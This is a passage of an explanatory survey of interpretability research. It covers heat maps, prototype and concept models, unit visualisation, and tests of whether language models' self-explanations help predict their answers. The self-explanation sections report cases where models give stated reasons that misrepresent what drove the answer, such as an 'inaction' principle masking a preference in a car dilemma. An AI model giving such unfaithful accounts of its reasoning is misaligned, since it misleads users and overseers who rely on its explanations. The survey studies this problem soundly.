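The overlap percentages also can't be compared with results from other tests. When the true reason for a decision is unknown, researchers often measure faithfulness by removing the highlighted parts of an input and checking how much the model's output changes. Nobody knows what score on such a test corresponds to an overlap of 85% or 70%. LIME found over 90% of the words used by simple models, but that figure isn't comparable either, because finding the right words is a different task from marking the right stretch of a curve.

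## Image classifiers: heat maps, prototypes and individual units

Baer and colleagues decided in advance which part of each curve determined its class. For a network trained on photographs, researchers don't know beforehand which pixels matter, so they have to compute the heat map from the network.

Most of the networks in these studies are convolutional networks, which slide small grids of weights, called filters, across the image. Each filter produces a feature map, a grid of numbers that are high where the image matches the filter's pattern. Later layers apply filters to earlier feature maps, so they can respond to more complex patterns, such as parts of an animal. The last layers turn the feature maps into a score for each class, and the class with the highest score is the network's prediction.

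### How to compute a heat map

The simplest heat map shows the gradient, which is how much the class score S would change if a pixel x changed slightly:

gradient = ∂S/∂x

In a linear model the gradient is the weight, but in a network it can differ from one input to another, as the effect of debt did in the loan network.

Gradient maps of photographs tend to look noisy, and researchers have proposed several variants:

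- Gradient × input multiplies each pixel's gradient by the pixel's value.
- Integrated gradients averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the real one, then multiplies it by the difference between the two.
- SmoothGrad averages the maps for many copies of the image with random noise added.
- Guided Backpropagation sets negative values to zero at each layer while working back from the score to the pixels.

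Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, used the feature maps of the last convolutional layer instead of the pixels. Their method has three steps:

1. For the chosen class, compute the gradient of its score y with respect to every cell of every feature map.
2. Average the gradients over each feature map A_k to get its weight: a_k = (1/Z) × sum over cells (i, j) of ∂y/∂A_k(i, j), where Z is the number of cells.
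3. Multiply each feature map by its weight, add them up and replace negative totals with zero: heat map = max(0, sum over k of a_k × A_k).

Suppose a network has only two feature maps of four cells each. One responds to pointed ears and has a weight of 0.5 for the class "cat". The other responds to wheels and has a weight of −0.2.

| Cell | Ears | Wheels | Weighted sum | Heat map |
|---|---|---|---|---|
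| Top left | 4 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| Top right | 1 | 3 | −0.1 | 0 |
| Bottom left | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Bottom right | 0 | 5 | −1 | 0 |

Only the top left cell lights up. The wheel in the bottom right counts against "cat", but on the map it looks the same as the empty cell beside it. Selvaraju and colleagues removed negative values because those values probably belong to other classes. They also proposed a separate map of the evidence against a class, made by reversing the gradients.

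Grad-CAM maps are coarse. In VGG, a network widely used at the time, the last feature maps have 14 × 14 cells, which the program enlarges to cover the photograph. For finer detail, Selvaraju and colleagues multiplied the enlarged map by a Guided Backpropagation map and called the combination Guided Grad-CAM.

Heat maps can reveal a badly trained network. Selvaraju and colleagues trained a network on image search results to tell doctors from nurses, and Grad-CAM heat maps showed that it relied on faces and hairstyles. In the search results, 78% of the doctors were men and 93% of the nurses were women. After the researchers added female doctors and male nurses to the training images, accuracy on a more balanced test rose from 82% to 90%.

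They also showed the maps to 43 online workers, who had to name which of the two kinds of object in a photograph each map was about. The workers were right 61% of the time with Guided Grad-CAM and 44% with Guided Backpropagation alone. Guessing would give about 50%.

### Heat maps of scrambled networks

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues tested whether heat maps depend on what a network has learned in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018). They replaced a trained network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the heat maps at each stage. A network with random weights has learned nothing, so a map that stays the same cannot explain what the trained network learned.

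When the model's weights were scrambled, plain gradient maps and Grad-CAM maps changed, but Guided Backpropagation and Guided Grad-CAM maps hardly did. Guided Grad-CAM had nevertheless done best in the test with online workers. Adebayo and colleagues first reported that Guided Backpropagation did not respond to scrambling at all. They corrected this on their code page, *sanity checks saliency*, explaining that the method ignores the weights of the higher layers but that its maps become distorted once the lower layers are random.

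The result for gradient × input and integrated gradients depended on how the researchers compared the maps. After they scrambled several blocks of layers, the outline of a bird was still visible. But when they included the signs of the values, the correlation between the original and new maps fell to about zero almost immediately. Both methods multiply gradients by the image itself. In a picture of a white digit on a black background, the background pixels are zero, so their products are zero whatever the gradient, and the digit stands out even if the network's weights are random.

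In another test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained networks until they memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. On new images, these networks did no better than random guessing. The networks' Guided Backpropagation maps looked different from those of properly trained networks but still highlighted plausible parts of each digit.

The researchers also ran an edge detector, a program that marks sharp changes in brightness without using a trained model. Its output closely resembled some of the heat maps. Someone who expects a bird classifier to use the bird's outline could easily accept either picture as an explanation.

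*Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) found that the outcome of the scrambling test depends on the images. It used pictures with more than one object, only one of which determined the label. Guided Backpropagation and the plain gradient both passed on these pictures. Their maps highlighted the relevant object and clearly differed from those of a random network. In an ordinary photograph of one bird, the bird may both be what the network uses and contain most of the edges, so the maps of a trained and a random network can look alike. The original result is therefore weaker evidence against Guided Backpropagation than it first seemed. Passing the test is also weak evidence that a map is accurate, because a map can change with the weights and still highlight the wrong pixels.

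### Where heat maps helped people predict a classifier

Colin, Fel and colleagues (2021), in *What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand*, tested whether people learn anything from heat maps that they can apply to new images. They recruited 1,150 people online for three tasks, each with two classes:

- Huskies and wolves: the network had learned to use the background, such as snow or grass, instead of the animal. It was wrong about half of the images people saw.
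- Leaves from two plant families: the researchers chose families that people could not tell apart by the shape of the leaf.
- Kit foxes and red foxes: the images came from ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. The network was again wrong about half of those people saw.

In each of three rounds, participants studied five images with the network's decisions, then predicted its decisions on seven new ones. Heat maps appeared only with the studied images, so they could not reveal the test answers. Participants could look back at those images instead of relying on memory. Each person saw one kind of heat map, no heat map, or a placebo map that marked eye-catching parts of the image without using the network. Because each person was in only one group, practice cannot explain the differences between groups, although it could in Hase and Bansal's study of text and tables.

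The table shows average accuracy over the three rounds. Bold marks results significantly better than those with no heat map.

| Heat map | Huskies and wolves | Leaves | Foxes |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 61.6% | 75.2% | 59.9% |
| Placebo | 58.6% | 76.7% | 56.1% |
| Gradient | 65.6% | **84.8%** | 60.0% |
| Integrated gradients | 71.1% | **83.4%** | 58.7% |
| SmoothGrad | **74.0%** | **85.0%** | 55.6% |
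| Grad-CAM | **82.5%** | 82.6% | 53.7% |
| Occlusion | **74.9%** | 82.6% | 55.4% |
| Gradient × input | 65.7% | 79.6% | 56.7% |

Occlusion covers one patch of the image at a time and records how far the score falls.

Grad-CAM heat maps raised people's accuracy at predicting the network's output by 21 percentage points for huskies and wolves. Even a coarse map can show that a network relies on the snow, and people who notice this can use it to predict the output for any new photograph. For leaves, the best maps added about 10 points. No method helped with the foxes, and most scores were slightly lower with heat maps than without.

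To look for a reason, Colin and colleagues measured faithfulness with the usual deletion test, which removes the pixels each map ranks highest. This measure did not explain why the maps failed for foxes. In the other two tasks, some of the most faithful methods were among the least useful to people. The relationship is uncertain because each task had only six methods, but the results don't support choosing heat maps by their deletion scores.

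The complexity of the heat maps did not explain the failure either. The best predictor of failure was how similar the highlighted regions of the two classes looked. If a map highlights the ears of both a kit fox and a red fox, a person learns where to look but not whether the size, shape or colour of the ears matters.

This explanation is plausible, but it is based on three tasks that also differed in other ways. The husky network had a rule that people can put into a few words, whereas the fox network may have had no rule simple enough to learn from 15 examples, even with a perfect explanation.

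### Networks that compare patches with training images

A prototype network explains a decision by showing past images that the new one resembles. *This Looks Like That* (2018) introduced the best-known one, ProtoPNet. *This Looks Like That, Because ... Explaining Prototypes for Interpretable Image Recognition* (2020) describes how it reaches a decision:

1. A convolutional network converts the photograph into a grid in which each cell is a list of numbers describing one patch.
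2. The program compares every cell with each prototype, a list of numbers of the same length taken from a patch of a training image. The smaller the distance between the two lists, the higher the similarity.
3. For each class, it multiplies the prototypes' similarity scores by fixed weights and adds them up. The class with the highest total wins.

Suppose one bird species has prototypes for a red crest and a white wing bar, with weights of 1.2 and 0.8. If a new photograph has similarities of 3 and 1 to these prototypes, the species scores (1.2 × 3) + (0.8 × 1) = 4.4. If a second species scores 3, the network chooses the first, and a user can see which training patches accounted for its score.

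ProtoPNet's last step is a linear model, so people can read it like any other. But the similarity scores come from a convolutional network, whose calculations nobody can read. The design loses little accuracy. On a dataset of 196 car models, ProtoPNet's accuracy was within 3 percentage points of an ordinary network's.

ProtoTree arranges prototypes in a decision tree. At each step, it checks whether the photograph contains a patch similar enough to one prototype, then follows the matching branch.

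BagNet, another network designed to be interpretable, gives every small region of the image a score for each class and adds up the scores, without using prototypes. Its heat map shows these scores, so the map is faithful by construction.

### Heat maps and prototypes in the same human tests

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) tested Grad-CAM, BagNet, ProtoPNet and ProtoTree in similar ways. They ran 19 studies with 50 online participants each, mostly using photographs of 200 bird species. They hid the species' names so that people had to use the explanations.

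In the agreement task, people saw one prediction with its explanation and judged whether the prediction was correct. In the distinction task, they saw explanations for four possible classes and chose the class they thought was correct, so random guessing would be right 25% of the time. With Grad-CAM and BagNet, they also chose the class they thought the network had predicted, which is a form of forward simulation.

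| Bird photographs | Grad-CAM | BagNet | ProtoPNet | ProtoTree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believed a correct prediction | 72.4% | 75.6% | 73.2% | 66.0% |
| Believed a wrong prediction | 67.2% | 57.6% | 53.6% | 62.8% |
| Chose the correct class, network right | 71.2% | 45.6% | 54.5% | 33.8% |
| Chose the correct class, network wrong | 26.4% | 32.0% | – | – |
| Chose the network's prediction, network right | 69.2% | 50.4% | – | – |
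| Chose the network's prediction, network wrong | 53.6% | 30.0% | – | – |

With every method, people believed more than half of the wrong predictions. If half the predictions were wrong, people responding this way would correctly judge about 53% of all predictions with Grad-CAM and 60% with ProtoPNet.

When the network was wrong, people shown Grad-CAM heat maps identified its prediction 53.6% of the time, but they identified the correct class only 26.4% of the time, no better than guessing. Even a faithful explanation can fail to reveal the right answer, because the evidence for a wrong decision may look as strong as the evidence for a right one.

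More surprisingly, people identified BagNet's predictions less often than those of an ordinary network with Grad-CAM, even though BagNet is interpretable by design and its maps are exact. BagNet always predicts the class with the most strongly coloured map, so people only had to compare four maps and choose the reddest. They identified the prediction 50% of the time when the network was right and 30% when it was wrong. Kim and colleagues concluded that the maps for the leading classes look too similar for people to tell apart.

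For prototype networks, participants rated how similar each patch looked to its prototype. Their ratings had no significant relationship with the network's scores for either ProtoTree (a correlation of 0.06) or ProtoPNet. Someone who reads "this patch looks like that one" will assume a visible resemblance, but the network may have measured something else. *This looks like what?* (2025), a review of prototype models, shows a ProtoTree example in which the network gave similarity scores of at least 0.96 to patches that people may find quite different. It describes this gap between the network's scores and human judgment as unresolved.

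Participants answered 86.5% of questions about a simple decision tree correctly, so confusion about trees probably doesn't explain ProtoTree's low scores. The full ProtoTree had 511 decision points and up to ten steps per bird. Pilot participants found it overwhelming, so Kim and colleagues asked people to make only the last two decisions themselves.

Participants still valued explanations, even though the explanations had not helped them much in detecting errors. On average, they would have switched to a model without explanations only if it were 6.2% more accurate in low-risk uses such as identifying birds, and 10.9% more accurate in high-risk uses such as self-driving cars.

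*On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers* (2023) objected to how HIVE tested prototype models. HIVE grouped the prototypes by class and hid the similarity scores, while many of these networks use all the scores at once. HIVE also asked for fine-grained ratings, which vary a lot between people. These objections apply to HIVE's results for ProtoPNet and ProtoTree, but not to those for Grad-CAM and BagNet. However, if HIVE had shown the similarity scores, people could have added them up to find the network's answer without looking at the bird. Kim and colleagues note that each study was small and that none of the participants were bird experts using a real application.

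Many newer image classifiers use vision transformers, which divide an image into patches and combine information from all of them at every layer. *Keypoint Counting Classifiers* (2025) compared three ways of explaining such classifiers, including two that use prototypes, and again found that people tended to trust wrong predictions when they saw explanations.

Prototypes may have become easier to recognise. *Tell me why* (2025) built them on large pre-trained vision networks and examined 50 images for each. On average, 86% of a prototype's images fitted a single category, such as a bird's breast, but the paper did not test whether this helps anyone understand a decision. In *DisParQ* (2026), 120 people saw a prototype and had to find the matching region in a new image. This comes closer to testing whether people and the network agree on which regions are similar, though a person could match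 every region and still not know which class the network would choose.

### Models that use named concepts

A concept bottleneck model first predicts a set of concepts that people have chosen and named, such as a bird's wing colour, and then predicts the class from those concepts alone. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (2020) reported accuracy comparable to that of ordinary networks. A user who sees that the model has mistaken a brown wing for a black one can correct the concept, and the model then recalculates its answer. Heat maps don't allow this kind of correction. Named concepts also provide part of what was missing in the fox example, because "pointed ears" describes a property as well as a place.

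A concept's name can be misleading, however. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) used heat maps and similar methods to find which pixels the concept predictions depended on, and found that those pixels did not correspond to anything meaningful in the image. A model might predict "black wing" from the rest of the bird, because certain species usually have black wings. The label would then often be right without describing what the model had detected.

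Researchers can also extract concepts from an ordinary network after training it. Mutahar and Miller (2022), in *Concept-based Explanations using Non-negative Concept Activation Vectors and Decision Tree*, used a program that finds recurring patterns in a network's feature maps and shows each as a set of highlighted image patches. They fitted two surrogate models to the same bird classifier, a decision tree over these concepts and a linear model. Seventy people each used one of the surrogates to predict which of four classes the network would choose for each of six photographs.

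| Surrogate | Agreement with the network | People's accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 78.7% | 74.7% |
| Linear model | 88.9% | 62.8% |

People predicted the network better with the less faithful surrogate. The agreement figures are averages over many settings, so they do not describe the exact trees and linear models people saw. The difference in people's accuracy is only just significant, and the study had no comparison group without an explanation. Still, the result fits the mushroom results in the comparison of rules and weights.

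The largest recent experiments on concepts, two studies with 705 participants, tested whether concepts help people make decisions (Bogani and Debole, 2026, *Are Concept Bottleneck Models Effective as Decision-Support Systems?*). People working with a concept bottleneck model could be more accurate than people working alone or with an AI that gave no explanation. This happened only when the task seemed difficult, the concepts were easy to identify and people changed concepts to see the effect.

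*The Impact of Concept Explanations and Interventions on Human-Machine Collaboration* (2025) also found that people learned by experimenting. Experts changed fewer concepts as the study went on, possibly because they had learned how the model behaved. Among lay people with an accurate model, nearly 75% of the changes switched a concept on or off. The paper also lists learning this way as a limitation, because users have to think of the right changes to try.

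Showing people examples can work better than giving them concept-based explanations. In *Do Users Benefit From Interpretable Vision?*, 240 people tried to identify which attributes of artificial images a classifier used. Those who compared images and the classifier's predictions did better than those with concept-based explanations. The results from 2025 and 2026 are more encouraging, but they come mostly from models that people could experiment with. Also, if a person and a model make better decisions together, that does not show that the person can predict the model's output.

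### Reading individual units

Some researchers try to understand a network by working out what each of its units responds to. In a convolutional network, a unit usually means one feature map. Researchers commonly show what activates a unit either by collecting the photographs that activate it most strongly or by using the gradient to generate an artificial image that does so, a technique called feature visualisation.

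Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, measured how well people can tell what activates individual units in nine networks. Participants saw nine images that strongly activated a unit and nine that activated it least. They then saw two new photographs and chose the one they thought would activate the unit more, so guessing would be right 50% of the time. The study tested 767 randomly chosen units with more than 1,900 participants.

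The networks differed in several ways:

- Size, from GoogLeNet with 6.8 million parameters to ConvNeXt-B with 89 million.
- Design, including wider, deeper and more densely connected convolutional networks and a vision transformer.
- Training data, from about 1 million images to 400 million.
- Resistance to tiny changes in the image that are meant to fool the network.

People shown photographs as the explanation chose correctly about 80% of the time for every network. None of the newer networks was easier to interpret than GoogLeNet (2014), and ConvNeXt and the vision transformer scored somewhat lower. Most differences between networks were too small to distinguish from noise. Networks that classified images more accurately, or made more human-like decisions, were no easier to interpret.

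Feature visualisations helped less than photographs for all nine networks. Training a network to resist tiny changes to an image made its visualisations more useful, but photographs were still better. *VITAL* (2025) has since improved the technique, and 58 participants found its images closer to what a unit responds to than earlier visualisations.

Even the 80% overstates how well people understood the units, because the two test photographs came from the extremes of the unit's responses. Zimmermann and colleagues repeated the test for two networks with slightly less extreme photographs, from around the 99th percentile. Accuracy dropped sharply, and with feature visualisations it was close to guessing. These photographs still activate the unit more than about 99% of images do, and the responses behind an ordinary decision are mostly weaker. People therefore understood the units least in the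 range that usually matters for the network's decisions.

One reason may be that a single unit can respond to several unrelated things. Researchers think networks represent more features than they have units by spreading each feature over many units. Zimmermann and colleagues acknowledge that their test assumes one feature per unit. *Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) avoids this assumption by using sparse autoencoders, separate networks that break the combined activity of many units into features meant to have one meaning each. It also describes later work that used an automated measure and traced the differences between networks mainly to a minority of units that are very hard to interpret.

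A unit with one clear meaning would still not explain a decision by itself. Suppose a network has three perfectly readable units and computes two scores:

- car = 0.2 × wheel + 0.6 × windscreen
- bicycle = 0.3 × wheel + 0.7 × handlebar

A photograph activates the wheel unit at 5, the windscreen unit at 4 and the handlebar unit at 0. The network chooses "car" because its score is 1 + 2.4 = 3.4, compared with 1.5 for "bicycle". The wheel unit is the most active, but it adds more to "bicycle" than to "car", so the windscreen explains why the network chose a car rather than a bicycle. People need to know the units' weights as well as their meanings to find this explanation. In a real network, many layers can separate a unit from the final score, and the effect of one unit can depend on the others.

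## Language models that explain their own answers

People need a separate method, such as a heat map, to find out why an image classifier labeled an image "car". They can ask a language model directly why it gave an answer, and its reply is called a self-explanation.

Suppose a bank uses a language model to decide on loans. The model refuses the woman with an income of 30 and a debt of 10, and when she asks why, it writes that her debt is too high for her income. She may find this clearer than a tree or a heat map. But the path through a tree is the calculation itself, and a heat map comes from the network's own numbers, while a self-explanation is just more output from the same model, written one word at a time. Nothing in this process guarantees that the stated reason is the one that mattered, and the text will be fluent even if it is unfaithful.

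The woman can test the explanation on other cases. If the model refused her because her debt is too high for her income, it should also refuse someone with the same income and a debt of 15. If it approves that person, the explanation was wrong or left out something important.

### Related questions as a test

In *Do Models Explain Themselves?*, Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2023) turned this idea into a test for language models. If a model answers that eagles can fly because all birds can fly, readers will expect it to answer that penguins can fly too.

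In one example, GPT-4 was asked whether it is hard to get a BLT, a bacon sandwich, in Casablanca. It said yes and explained that Morocco is a mostly Muslim country where people do not commonly eat pork. A reader would expect it to say that pork belly is also hard to find there, but GPT-4 said it was not. The facts in the explanation were correct, but they misled readers about how GPT-4 would answer a related question.

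The method has four steps:

1. The model answers a question and explains its answer.
2. Language models write related questions that the explanation might settle.
3. People read the explanation and decide which answer it implies for each new question, or that it implies none.
4. The model answers the new questions. Precision is the share of implied answers that match the model's real ones.

For example, if an explanation implies answers to six new questions and the model gives five of them, precision is 5/6, or 83%.

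Precision on general-knowledge questions that take several steps to answer was 77% for GPT-3.5 and 81% to 84% for GPT-4. Guessing would give about 50%. Precision was higher (85% to 93%) when the models had to choose the better of two replies to a post, but GPT-4 replaced the human readers in that task. Writing the reasons before or after the answer made no clear difference.

People's ratings of how correct and coherent an explanation was had almost no correlation with its precision (about 0.01). Disagreement between raters does not explain this, because their ratings had a correlation of 0.39 with each other.

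As a check, the researchers also made a model justify the answer it had rejected. Precision fell from 83% to 38%, so the test can detect badly wrong explanations.

Chen and colleagues did not measure how well people could predict the new answers without an explanation, so readers might have guessed many of them without one. They also left out new questions that the explanation did not settle, which made up about four in ten on the general-knowledge task. Leaving these out can favour narrow explanations, as letting people skip questions did in the comparison of Anchors with LIME. They separately measured how varied the remaining questions were and found no relation between this variety and precision.

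### Gains for 18 language models

Mayne, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *A Positive Case for Faithfulness*, added the missing baseline. They tested 18 models from the Qwen 3, Gemma 3, GPT-5, Claude 4.5 and Gemini 3 families. The models read short descriptions based on seven datasets and judged, for example, whether a patient had heart disease, whether an employee would soon leave, or which group of people a car should hit.

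The researchers paired each case with a similar one from the same dataset. Except in the moral dilemmas, the paired cases differed in at most two features, such as a patient's age and cholesterol level. Using real records avoided the impossible patients that automatic editing can produce. Each dataset had 1,000 pairs, for a total of 7,000.

Five AI models, rather than people, made the predictions. Each received the first case, the tested model's answer to it, and the second case. It then predicted the tested model's answer to the second case twice, first without the explanation of the first answer and then with it.

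There is less room for improvement when accuracy is already high, so Mayne and colleagues divided the simulatability gain by the largest gain possible:

normalised gain = (accuracy with explanation − accuracy without) / (1 − accuracy without)

If accuracy rises from 0.80 to 0.86, the normalised gain is 0.06 / 0.20 = 0.30, or 30%. A rise from 0.50 to 0.56 gives 12%. A negative value means the predictors did worse with the explanation.

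These are the results for six of the models. The numbers after Qwen 3 and Gemma 3 are billions of parameters.

| Model | Accuracy without explanation | Accuracy with explanation | Normalised gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 0.6B | 65.7% | 69.5% | 11.0% |
| Qwen 3 32B | 71.2% | 81.4% | 35.6% |
| Gemma 3 4B | 70.4% | 81.2% | 36.5% |
| GPT-5.2 | 72.5% | 82.1% | 34.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 74.0% | 81.4% | 28.4% |
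| Gemini 3 Pro | 71.6% | 79.7% | 28.4% |

Explanations helped for all 18 models, with normalised gains between 11% and 37%. The smallest models gave the least useful explanations, but above a modest size, usefulness showed no clear trend with size. Explanations from Gemma 3 4B, which is small enough to run on a laptop, were as useful as those from any of the commercial models.

The gains varied more between datasets, from 43% for diabetes to 6% for the moral dilemmas. For every Gemma 3 model, predictors did worse on the dilemmas with the model's explanations than without them. The normalised gain for the 12B version was −30%.

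Some prediction errors are unavoidable because a language model may answer the same question differently each time. The researchers estimated that always predicting the most common answer would achieve a normalised gain of 78% for Qwen 3 32B and 91% for Gemma 3 27B. The measured gains were 36% and 35%, so most of the shortfall has other causes.

The models also rated their confidence in each answer. Explanations raised the predictors' accuracy by 11.9 percentage points for high-confidence answers and 4.5 points for low-confidence answers, even though the high-confidence answers were correct less often. A user could treat stated confidence as a rough sign of how well the explanation will help predict other answers, but not of whether the answer is right.

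The gain also depends on which model makes the predictions. Explanations raised accuracy by about 12 points for Qwen 3 32B and by about 5 for GPT-5 mini, which was the more accurate of the two without them. The normalised gains were 34% and 24% respectively. Part of the benefit came from reducing the predictors' bias towards predicting that the tested model's answer would change. When the answer stayed the same, they wrongly predicted a change in 17% to 39% of cases without an explanation and in 12% to 20% with one.

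All 18 models date from 2025, and companies have since released more capable ones. Because there was no trend among the larger models, it is hard to say whether newer ones would do better.

### How much comes from self-knowledge

Predictors might benefit from any sensible explanation of an answer, whichever model wrote it. To test this, Mayne and colleagues replaced each self-explanation with one from a model in another family that had given the same answer. They used the top three models in each family, or both models for Gemini 3.

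| Family | Normalised gain, own explanation | Normalised gain, another model's |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 | 34.2% | 31.2% |
| Gemma 3 | 35.0% | 33.2% |
| GPT-5 | 35.9% | 31.7% |
| Claude 4.5 | 30.2% | 28.0% |
| Gemini 3 | 32.9% | 30.2% |

In every model family, a model's own explanation helped predictors anticipate its answers better than another model's explanation did. In one case, GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both predicted that an employee would leave. GPT-5.2 emphasised her short time at the company, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 listed several factors, including her low salary and junior position. The two models gave different answers for a similar employee with more education and a longer time at the company. All five predictors correctly predicted each model's answer for this second employee when they had that model's own explanation, and were wrong when they had the other model's.

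Mayne and colleagues concluded that models know some things about themselves that outside observers don't. But in the table, about nine tenths of the gain remained when another model wrote the explanation. So most of what helped the predictors was available to any capable model that saw the case and the answer. Some of the remaining advantage may come from reasoning text that only the model itself had seen, although the Gemma 3 models, which write no such text, also had a small advantage.

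### Self-explanations compared with feature attributions

*Not All Explanations Simulate Equally* compares self-explanations with feature attributions put into words. The attribution method, like LIME, uses altered versions of the input. Three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters answered questions about a passage. GPT-5-mini then predicted their answers to another question about the same passage, with or without an explanation of the first answer.

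| Explanation | Gain in exactly correct predictions, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Step-by-step reasoning written before the answer | 18.4 to 24.0 |
| Fixed phrase naming the most important sentence | 9.9 to 16.9 |
| Fixed phrase naming the sentence and its key words | 8.1 to 8.9 |
| Justification written after the answer | 2.8 to 4.5 |
| Attribution rewritten as fluent prose | 1.7 to 2.4 |
| Fixed phrase naming the most important word | −1.1 to 0.6 |

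Plainly stating which sentence mattered was much more useful than the model's own justification after the fact. Fluent rewriting added little, and single words gave too little context.

The advantage of step-by-step reasoning is harder to interpret because both questions were about the same passage. In one example, a model wrote that the passage mentions an Office of Western Medicine but never an Office of Eastern Medicine. The next question asked when the Office of Eastern Medicine was founded, so the reasoning practically gave the predictor the answer. Llama 3's reasoning improved GPT-5-mini's predictions of Llama 3's own answers by 24.0 points, but it also improved predictions of the other two models' answers by 18.2 points on average. Most of the benefit therefore came from information about the passage. This may be why reasoning helped so much more here than justifications written after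 the answer, although Chen and colleagues had found no clear difference between the two.

### Explanations that left every predictor wrong

In some cases in the study of 18 models, all five predictors were wrong even though they had the explanation. Mayne and colleagues call such explanations highly misleading. The rate was 15% for Qwen 3 0.6B and between about 6% and 9% for the commercial models.

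In one dilemma, a car must either continue straight and kill four men or swerve and kill four women. GPT-5.2 chose to continue straight. It explained that the numbers were equal, so it would follow the principle of not taking active measures. Anyone who believed this would expect it to continue straight if the men and women changed places, but in that version it chose to swerve into the men. Claude Opus 4.5 did much the same.

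Both models' choices fit a preference for saving the women, which the stated principle hides. This case was not typical. When the models predicted people's incomes, misleading explanations were more common for pairs of people who differed in education or occupation, but not for pairs who differed in sex, race or age. The researchers think the models mostly had trouble describing how they used the features that matter for the task.

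The term "misleading" may overstate the harm, because the count includes cases that predictors would have got wrong even without an explanation. Predictions from five AI predictors are also not independent of each other. In experiments by Poché and colleagues, three different AI predictors gave the same prediction about 85% of the time.

### What people gain from self-explanations

Explanations that help AI predictors anticipate a model's answers matter to users only if they help people too. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026) tested people as well as AI predictors. Twenty-eight student volunteers saw a starter question, GPT-4's answer to it and a yes-or-no follow-up question, then predicted GPT-4's answer to the follow-up. Later they repeated the task on the same items with GPT-4's explanation added. Each time, they rated their confidence from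 1 to 5.

Accuracy rose from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38. The results depended on how the follow-up question differed from the starter:

| Follow-up question | Without explanation | With explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Adds relevant facts | 76% | 82% |
| Replaces a key term with a related one | 76% | 80% |
| Changes a word such as "all" to "some" | 82% | 84% |
| Written freely by a language model (three sets) | 53% | 53% |
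| Changes an assumption | 36% | 40% |

When a follow-up question changed an assumption, people did worse than chance, with or without an explanation. One starter question asked whether Dustin Hoffman's Oscars could replace the pins in a bowling alley. GPT-4 answered no, explaining that they have the wrong shape and weight, serve a different purpose and would probably get damaged. The follow-up asked what would happen if the Oscars had the size, shape and weight of real pins. The explanation doesn't show which reason was decisive, so a reader cannot tell whether removing one would change the answer.

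People predicted the model's answers best when the explanation stated a criterion that applied directly to the follow-up question. But a persuasive detail led some to switch from a correct prediction to a wrong one. After reading an explanation that compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs, one participant assumed that GPT-4 would call police work dangerous.

The overall gain of two points is about 15 more correct answers out of 700. If the two rounds were separate samples of 700 independent answers, chance could easily move the difference by five points either way. Using the same questions twice reduces this uncertainty, but having only 28 people and 50 starter questions increases it. The study therefore cannot distinguish a small gain from none, though it would probably have detected a gain of ten points. The rise in confidence is much larger and less likely to be due to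 chance. As in Hase and Bansal's study, practice could also explain part of either change.

Hong and Roth also tested two AI predictors, which appeared to gain far more from explanations than people did. The stronger one, GPT-4.1, gained about 15 points on average. But people had to answer every question, while GPT-4.1 could decline, which the score counted as a mistake. Most of its gain came from answering more often. In one typical condition, the share of questions it answered rose from 59% to 80% with explanations, while its accuracy on those questions rose only from 83% to 87%.

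On the questions that people also answered, the AI's yes-or-no predictions matched theirs about 60% of the time, with or without explanations. Random guessing would produce 50% agreement. Chen and colleagues had found that GPT-4 agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other, but their task was deciding what an explanation logically implies, not predicting what a model will do. The gains of AI predictors therefore may not apply to people.

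The two 2026 studies also used different models and questions. People predicted how GPT-4, a model from 2023, would answer general-knowledge questions, while the AI predictors predicted how models from 2025 would respond to standard descriptions of patients, employees and other cases. Explanations might help people more with those cases, but neither study tested this.

### Finding causes by editing prompts

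Researchers can also look for the cause of an answer without asking the model. In *Would This Change Your Answer?*, Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026) describe an automated system called CHIVE, which investigates odd behaviour by changing the prompt and watching what happens:

1. It runs a language model 30 times on each of many prompts, mostly from real conversations.
2. A second AI reads the responses and picks out something unexpected.
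3. That AI forms ideas about the cause and tests them with 5 to 15 edited prompts, comparing how often the behaviour occurs.
4. A separate AI judges how well the experiments support the explanation.

In one investigation, Gemma 3 27B had to explain a computer program containing this function:

randomNum(max, min) = floor(random × max) + min

Here "random" is a number from 0 up to but not including 1, and "floor" rounds down. For randomNum(10, 2), the first part gives a whole number from 0 to 9, so the result lies between 2 and 11. Gemma gave the wrong range, 2 to 9, in 26 of 30 responses. When CHIVE renamed "max" and "min" to "a" and "b", Gemma made the mistake in only one of 30. Other names that suggested a range, such as "upper" and "lower", also led to the mistake. Gemma had apparently relied on the names instead of working through the arithmetic.

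Karvonen and colleagues used such experiments to test whether three tools help predict a model's behaviour. The tools read activations, the numbers a network computes internally as it processes a text:

- Activation oracles are language models that answer questions about another model's activations.
- A natural-language autoencoder turns an activation into a written description.
- Sparse autoencoders, which researchers also use on image classifiers, split an activation into separate features.

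An AI predictor, Claude Opus 4.8, read a conversation and a claim that a particular edit would change the model's behaviour, then estimated the probability that the claim was true. A claim counted as true if the edit changed how often the behaviour occurred by at least 50 percentage points, and as false if the change was at most 15 points. The predictor could use a tool up to five times but could not change the prompt or activations, since that would amount to running the experiment.

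None of the tools improved the AI's predictions for either Gemma 3 27B or Qwen3-8B. The result was similar when GPT-5.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro made the predictions, and when another AI worked overnight to improve each tool's instructions.

The tools did affect individual predictions, but the misleading cases offset the helpful ones. Their output usually mentioned both the part of the prompt in question and the behaviour, but almost never a causal link between them. The natural-language autoencoder stated such a link for only 0.6% of the true claims. Similarly, in the image example, knowing that the wheel unit was active did not explain the choice.

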